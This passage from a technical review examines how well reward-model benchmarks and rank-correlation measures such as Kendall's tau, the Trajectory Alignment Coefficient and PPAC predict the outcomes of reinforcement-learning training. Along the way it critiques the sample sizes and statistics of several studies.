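RRM-32B accounts for most of the apparent failure of accuracy. With all seven reward models, the interval for accuracy on HelpSteer3 runs from −0.53 to 0.88, and Williams' test for the difference between the fidelity score's 0.95 and accuracy's 0.37 gives a p-value of 0.07. That p-value is optimistic because the test treats six versions of two models as six independent models. The fidelity score remains ahead in every row, so it may well be the better measure, but the evidence for a large advantage comes from RRM-32B.

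The direct comparison between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B is more persuasive than the correlations because the two models had nearly equal accuracy but produced opposite training results. Poor reasoning is a plausible cause, but Malik and colleagues' results suggest that a mismatch between model families could be another, since RRM-32B is the only one of the seven models outside the policy's Qwen3 family. Training a policy from RRM-32B's own family would help separate the two explanations.

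### Five and six reward models

*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest correlation in this group of studies, from the smallest sample. The benchmark tests how well models that process both text and images can judge individual steps taken by an agent, such as a click on a web page. To validate it, the researchers used five of these models to guide GPT-4o through 100 web tasks. The agent explored the highest-scoring steps first and turned back when the scores dropped. Across the five models, benchmark accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the success rate (p = 0.003).

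This correlation passes the threshold of 0.878 for five models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.73 to just under 1. However, the experiment involved no training, so the result is closer to the best-of-n findings than to the PPO ones. The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen2-VL and the small Phi-3.5-vision. They differ greatly in general ability, so almost any test that separates large models from small ones might have predicted their success. With 100 tasks, each success rate also has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. This noise would normally keep a correlation below 0.98 unless the success rates were very widely spread, so luck may have contributed to the high correlation.

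Ma and colleagues used six reward models and got rhos of 0.257 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.371 for PPO, both far below the required 0.886. They describe their benchmark as significantly better than two earlier ones, whose rhos were between 0.03 and 0.14. But with six items, swapping two neighbours in one ranking can change rho by as much as 0.29, so a single swap could account for these gaps.

They also report a normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) of 0.918 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.927 for PPO. This measure gives most of its weight to the top of the ranking and equals 1 for a perfect order. With Ma and colleagues' formula, a random order of six models scores 0.70 on average, about the same as the two earlier benchmarks. Any order that puts the best model first scores at least 0.90, and such orders average 0.94. The new benchmark's NDCG therefore reflects one correct placement,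 InternLM2-7B at the top, which a random order would get right one time in six.

Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by citing the narrow interval around each accuracy, but narrow intervals do not make up for testing only six reward models. With a million comparisons per subject area, each interval would shrink from about ±3 percentage points to about ±0.1, and the benchmark order of the six models would be practically certain. If that order stayed the same, rho for best-of-16 sampling would still be 0.257.

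The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the downstream scores. After PPO with one of the Skywork models, the policy scored 0.04, 0.36 and 0.02 in the three subject areas, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the untrained policy. With scores this erratic, another training run might produce a different order. The order might also change under more usual conditions, because the policy had only half a billion parameters and PPO ran without a KL penalty.

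The intervals also leave much of the benchmark order uncertain. In two of the three subject areas, the intervals of the top five reward models all overlap. A paired analysis could probably separate some of these models, since they all judged the same answers. InternLM2-1.8B is the only model whose position is clear from the intervals in all three areas. It ranked last in each but second in both downstream tests, which makes its placement the benchmark's worst prediction.

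## Kendall's tau for reward functions in robotics and control

Engineers who train robots and simulated agents often write the reward by hand, as a formula that gives or deducts points at every step. A driving agent, for example, might gain points for progress and lose them for a collision. If the formula weights such events badly, engineers usually find out only after training an agent and watching it. They can check the formula earlier by having a person rank recorded behaviours and computing the rank correlation between that ranking and the formula's.

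### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this check into the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A trajectory is a record of one run, and its return is the sum of its rewards,

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_{t+1},$$

where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The reward function ranks the trajectory with the higher return first. TAC is tau-b over the pairs that the person compared:

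$$\mathrm{TAC} = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_m)(C+D+T_h)}}.$$

As before, $T_m$ counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and $T_h$ counts the pairs that only the person ties. The person's preferences must be transitive but need not cover every pair.

The same method works for behaviour that involves chance, with expected returns in place of returns. In the paper's driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, risky driving, ends safely 90% of the time and in a crash 10%, so its expected return is 9 − 5 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks risky driving above staying parked, but most people would prefer to stay parked. The next table shows the effect of a larger penalty for crashes.

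| Return for a crash | Expected return of risky driving | C | D | $T_m$ | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5}$ = 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without ties, TAC is again twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so the first row's accuracy of 5/6 gives 0.67. In the second row, counting the tie as half correct would give 0.83 instead of 0.91.

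The result depends on which options are compared. Without risky driving, all three reward functions would have a TAC of 1. If risky driving ended in a crash only 1% of the time and the person still preferred to stay parked, even the third reward function's TAC would drop to 0.67.

### Reward shaping

Engineers often add a term that guides an agent towards its goal. In potential-based shaping, they choose a function Φ of the state, such as the negative distance to the goal, and replace the reward $r$ with

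$$r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. When the shaped rewards are added up, the term $\gamma\Phi(s')$ from each step cancels the term $-\Phi(s)$ from the next, and in an endless run only the first potential remains:

$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0).$$

Potential-based shaping with a function Φ changes the returns of two trajectories by the same amount if they start in the same state, so their order stays the same. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is unaffected by every such Φ if and only if the behaviours in each pair share a distribution of starting states. The starting state plays the same role as the prompt for a language model.

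If a run stops after T steps, a term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is left over. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 200 steps, as in the experiments below, this term is 13% of the final potential, which is enough to reorder two runs with nearly equal returns. TAC also stays the same if all rewards are multiplied by a positive number. Adding a positive constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the ranking of endless runs, but it favours longer runs when some end early.

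This invariance prevents TAC from penalising a harmless change. But shaping can make training much faster or slower, and TAC can't detect that either.

### Two user studies

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world in which an agent should avoid hunger but can't eat while it is thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and then picked the better of two reward functions, in four rounds under each of three conditions.

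| Information | Better reward function chosen | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Plus TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| Plus TAC and a plot of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The differences from the first row are significant for both measures. Nine of the 11 participants (82%) found the information in one of the TAC conditions most useful, although the 95% interval for that share is 48% to 98%.

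All 11 participants tried all three conditions, so even this small sample provides reasonable evidence that the score helped with these choices. But in 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with one reward function failed almost completely, with average final returns below 2, while those trained with the other averaged between 30 and 52. The study therefore supports using TAC to reject bad reward functions, but it provides little evidence about using TAC to choose between two good ones. The ranking also came from the task's own performance measure, so the study did not test how TAC performs when the ranking contains human errors.

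The TAC ranking of 54 reward functions from only 12 trajectories had an average tau of 0.83 with the ranking from 1,200 trajectories, so about one pair of reward functions in 12 changed order. With 100 trajectories, the average tau was 0.98. An individual TAC value from 12 trajectories is imprecise, since the standard error for unrelated rankings is 0.22.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land on a pad. One of the paper's authors had chosen the better video clip in each of 148 pairs, and participants watched 15 of those pairs. All participants could see the returns their current weights gave the clips, and six also saw TAC. The researchers then trained agents with each person's final weights and recorded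 how often the agents landed on the pad in 125 test runs.

Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time on average in the TAC group and 20% in the other group. The TAC group also reported a lower workload (2.8 against 4.1). This evidence is encouraging but far from conclusive. The p-value for landings is 0.042 in a one-sided test, but would be about 0.08 in a two-sided test. If one of the people in the TAC group whose agents always landed on the pad had failed instead, even the one-sided value would have been 0.12.

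The individual results show how well TAC predicted the outcome of training.

| TAC of final weights | Landed on the pad | Saw TAC while tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0% | no |
| 0.41 | 0% | no |
| 0.42 | 0% | yes |
| 0.61 | 0% | no |
| 0.62 | 100% | yes |
| 0.64 | 99% | no |
| 0.68 | 0% | no |
| 0.73 | 17% | yes |
| 0.75 | 60% | yes |
| 0.76 | 100% | yes |
| 0.81 | 99% | yes |

Spearman's rho between the first two columns is 0.65, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.90. Low TACs reliably went with failure, but TACs between 0.6 and 0.75 were almost uninformative. The reward functions with TACs of 0.62 and 0.68 had the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and safe landing. The one that failed penalised tilting ten times as heavily and also penalised engine use. Small penalties add up over a run and may have discouraged the agent from landing, but the problem evidently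 did not show in the clips.

### The coefficient as a training target

Tuning took an average of 44 adjustments even with TAC, so the researchers also trained reward models to maximise it directly. Tau depends only on the signs of differences, which give an optimiser no gradient to follow. Soft-TAC replaces the sign with tanh, a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1:

$$\text{Soft-TAC} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i \tanh\big(\alpha\,[G_i^{(1)} - G_i^{(2)}]\big),$$

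where $y_i$ is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise. As α grows, this approaches TAC for data without ties. The experiments used α = 1, so a correctly ordered pair contributes 0.10 if the returns differ by 0.1 and 0.995 if they differ by 3.

Soft-TAC differs most from the usual Bradley–Terry loss on pairs that the reward model ranks opposite to the label by a wide margin. If the returns of such a pair differ by 3, the gradient is 0.95 for the Bradley–Terry loss and 0.01 for Soft-TAC. Such pairs therefore barely affect training with Soft-TAC, which helps if the label is wrong but slows learning if the reward model is wrong.

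Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for very large α, label errors do not change the best solution if each label is more likely to be right than wrong. As with tau, such errors shrink a pair's expected contribution without reversing its sign. But the proof assumes that some available reward function orders every pair correctly. If none does, training must compromise between pairs, and errors can change the best compromise by reducing the weight of close pairs.

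In Lunar Lander, agents trained with Soft-TAC reward models landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for agents trained with Bradley–Terry reward models, but with ten training seeds each the difference was not significant (p = 0.29). Agents trained with the environment's standard reward landed on the pad 100% of the time. The two losses gave almost equal results in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Soft-TAC did better in Reacher, a simulated arm, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.055).

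The clearest gain came in the driving simulator Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers learned a single weight, for progress along the track. Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0 and an average lap time of 271 seconds, compared with 0.5 and 278 seconds for the Bradley–Terry loss. The labels came from lap times, so this result does not show how Soft-TAC handles human preferences about speed.

The Hopper and Reacher data came from *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), which uses a similar idea with ratings. Its method draws one trajectory from each rating level, ranks the predicted returns with a smooth approximation, and minimises the mean squared difference $L$ between these ranks and the ratings. With exact ranks and $n$ levels, Spearman's rho is $1-6L/(n^2-1)$, so minimising $L$ maximises rho.

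Once TAC is the training target, a high value on the training pairs shows only that the optimiser worked. The same is largely true of Bradley–Terry training, which aims to order the same pairs correctly. New pairs give a fair estimate of agreement only if nobody has used them to choose between versions. For example, an engineer might try 18 settings, as many as in the Lunar Lander search, and keep the one with the highest TAC on 148 pairs. If all 18 had a true TAC of 0.7 and their errors were independent, the winner's TAC would appear about 0.1 higher than it is. The researchers used TAC to decide when to stop training.

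People who can see TAC while tuning reward weights are optimising TAC too, so it is no longer an independent measure of their success. The final weights had an average TAC of 0.68 in the group that saw it and 0.52 in the other group. Landing rates and lap times were still independent measures. Engineers without such a measure need people to judge the trained agent's behaviour, since even new pairs from the original source may not include that behaviour.

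### A ranked sequence of policies

At the AAAI conference in 2026, Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, presented a measure that generates its own intermediate behaviours. The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) starts from pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories:

1. From the preferred trajectories, estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as the expert would.
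2. Train a first policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Create better policies by repeatedly multiplying the probability of each action by $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$ and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.
4. Select K policies at roughly even steps of estimated quality.
5. Run each policy from the starting state of every pair, and rank the policies by their returns under the candidate reward model.
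6. Calculate Spearman's rho between this ranking and the order of construction, and average it over the pairs.

The method assumes that all preferred trajectories come from one optimal policy and all rejected ones from another. This assumption often fails for real preference data, because the winner of one comparison may be worse than the loser of another.

A small counterexample shows that an exact update can make the policy worse, although Wang and colleagues also state that each one improves the policy from every state. Suppose a robot can stay put for a return of 0 or take a shortcut, which returns 1 if it handles the next step correctly and −1 if it does not. The current policy takes the shortcut half the time and, when it does, handles the next step correctly 1% of the time, for an expected return of −0.49. With α = 1, one update raises these probabilities to 73% and 7%, and the expected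 return falls to −0.63. The update favors the shortcut because the expert would handle the next step well, but the policy has not yet learned to do so.

The constructed order was nearly right in the paper's experiments, since the true reward had a PPAC close to 1. These experiments tested five reward models on DoorKey, a grid-world task with a key and a door, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

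| Reward model | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

STARC, an earlier measure of distance from a known true reward, wrongly treated the shaped version as clearly different from the original. Wang and colleagues conclude that pairwise preferences, as used by TAC, are too coarse. But every pair in this test compared a fully trained agent with a half-trained one, and a reward model can order those correctly despite a distracting bonus. PPAC had five policies to rank in DoorKey and 20 in HalfCheetah. TAC might also have separated the reward models if it had used the same policies, so PPAC's advantage probably comes from the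 intermediate behaviours. The researchers also ranked the five reward models by quality themselves and did not train agents to check whether PPAC predicts the results.

### The spread of behaviours

Tau also depends on how much the behaviours differ, because easy pairs raise it. The earlier model of a reward score with normal noise shows how large this effect can be. Here the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and only the spread of true quality changes.

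| Standard deviation of true quality | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The reward model's errors are the same size in every row. Choosing trajectories from low, medium and high performers, as in the Hungry-Thirsty study, therefore raises tau as well as covering more kinds of behaviour.

*Rewarding DINO* tests a reward model that scores camera images of a robot arm against a written goal, and calculates tau over the moments within each run. Tau was much higher for expert runs than for random ones, although the training data included both. The true reward stays low in a random run, so the order depends on tiny differences. On closing a drawer, a task left out of training, tau was 0.47 overall but 0.72 on expert runs, partly because the true reward was almost always zero in the random runs.

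Expert runs are also easy because a score that only counted seconds would have a tau of 1 if the true reward rose at every step. Random runs are harder, and they matter more for training from scratch because an untrained agent behaves almost randomly.

A fixed threshold doesn't account for any of this. *TrustRoboReward* calls a rho of 0.50 with human ratings the conventional threshold for a strong correlation, and reports that its model was the only one of its size to pass, with 0.55 on paired judgements, compared with 0.49 for the earlier RoboReward model. With 1,000 independent ratings, the 95% intervals would be 0.50 to 0.59 and 0.44 to 0.54, so the earlier model's true rho could also be above the threshold. In the noise model above, rho passes 0.50 once the standard deviation of true quality exceeds about 0.6, so a more varied test set could put either model above the threshold.

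The paper also tests the reward models more directly by using each one to optimise the generation of robot videos, which three annotators then compared. The new model won about 69% of 68 comparisons, with a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 79%. This is better evidence of usefulness than passing the threshold, although the test used generated videos rather than a working robot.

### Higher tau, worse policies

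Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, compared tau with the results of training. The task was to push three blocks into a zone. They learned rewards from videos of three differently shaped agents and used those rewards to train a fourth. They simulated all human feedback from the true reward. They measured tau between learned and true returns on 400 held-out runs of the fourth agent.

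| Reward method | Tau | Accuracy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-RLHF, from preference comparisons | 0.80 | 85% | good |
| XIRL, from successful videos only | 0.78 | 84% | best |
| XIRL, from videos of mixed quality | 0.61 | 75% | failed |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | 76% | poor |
| XIRL-Buckets, from videos grouped by quality | 0.52 | 71% | good |
| XTriplets, from rankings of three videos | 0.44 | 67% | poor |

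The tau values are about 0.1 higher than 2 × accuracy − 1, probably because of ties. If a quarter of the runs moved no blocks into the zone, about 6% of pairs would have equal true returns. Counting those pairs as wrong would lower accuracy, whereas tau-b adjusts for ties, and this difference would explain most of the gap.

XIRL-Buckets had a lower tau than the goal classifier and the mixed-quality version of XIRL but trained a much better policy than either. Six methods are too few to estimate how well tau predicts training, but these results show that a higher tau does not guarantee a better policy. The mixed-quality version of XIRL had a moderately high tau even though it gave high rewards at the end of failed runs as well as successful ones.

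XIRL trained on successful videos produced a better policy than the true reward did, even though the true reward has a tau of 1 with itself. The true reward changed only when a block entered or left the zone, while XIRL also rewarded progress along the way, including the trip back to collect more blocks. TAC and the tau in this experiment use the total reward for a run, so neither depends on whether the reward arrives early enough to guide learning.
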